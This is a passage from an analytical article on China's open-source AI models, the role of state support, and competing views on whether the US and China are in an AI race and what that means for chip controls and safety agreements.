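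The timing suggests, but doesn't show, that state support caused the rise. Over the same period, the number of open American models grew from 213 to 622 without a comparable national programme. That is a slower rate but a larger absolute increase. Companies also have commercial reasons to publish their models. Sun argues that when computing power is scarce, it makes sense to give a model away and compete on efficiency, and that DeepSeek's choice served the state's goals only by coincidence. An open model can also help a little-known start-up attract customers, staff and investors.

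Luong accepts that it is an "open question" whether China prefers this approach or has adapted to a shortage of chips. The filings can't help answer this because they don't record whether the public can download a model. The best test would be a case where a leading company wanted to keep its best model private for profit. If officials made it publish the model, that would be strong evidence of state direction. The five-year plan supports open-source AI but, as Chorzempa notes, doesn't prevent companies such as Alibaba from becoming more closed.

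### What happens to the race?

Qian and Luong both describe an industry in which companies adapt models for many uses, spread them quickly and worry less than American laboratories about a single path to AGI. Qian concludes that the idea of a US-China race is misleading, while Luong describes the two countries as "locked in a contest" over AI and argues that China is trying to win it by different means. In Luong's account, cheap and widely used models attract more developers, while factories and robots produce data for improving the next models. The filings can't settle this disagreement because it is about what would count as winning.

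Official Chinese documents support Luong on the point that the government sees AI as an area of international competition. The 2017 plan called AI "a new focus of international competition", and the 2026 plan refers to securing the "strategic initiative" in it. A government can see itself as competing with the United States even if its companies mainly want customers. American AI companies are private and have rivals at home too, and few people take that as proof that the United States isn't in a race. Luong's commission exists to advise Congress on risks from China, so one would expect it to stress the contest in its papers.

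Ding objects to a more specific version of the race, a two-year sprint to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. In ChinAI, Ding argues that many of the people who shaped the American chip controls of October 2022 imagined such a sprint. Ding thought AGI had been forecast as "two years away" for too long for such forecasts to be a sound basis for policy. This objection depends on how fast AI improves, which a list of Chinese chatbots doesn't measure. Costigan's reading of the five-year plan gives Ding some support, since Chinese officials seem to want companies to make AI useful now and treat AGI as a longer-term project. But official restraint doesn't stop companies such as DeepSeek from pursuing AGI.

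Controls on advanced chips would make the most sense if the AI race were a short one to build a single decisive system, because delaying Chinese laboratories by a year or two could settle it. They would have much less effect if the contest is over who uses AI most widely. Luong points out that a small model for inspecting products in a factory doesn't need the most advanced chips. If Qian is right that many private companies lead the work, a safety agreement between the two governments would also have to reach dozens of Chinese developers with different interests. The Chinese government has a way to reach those that serve the public, because they already have to file with the CAC.
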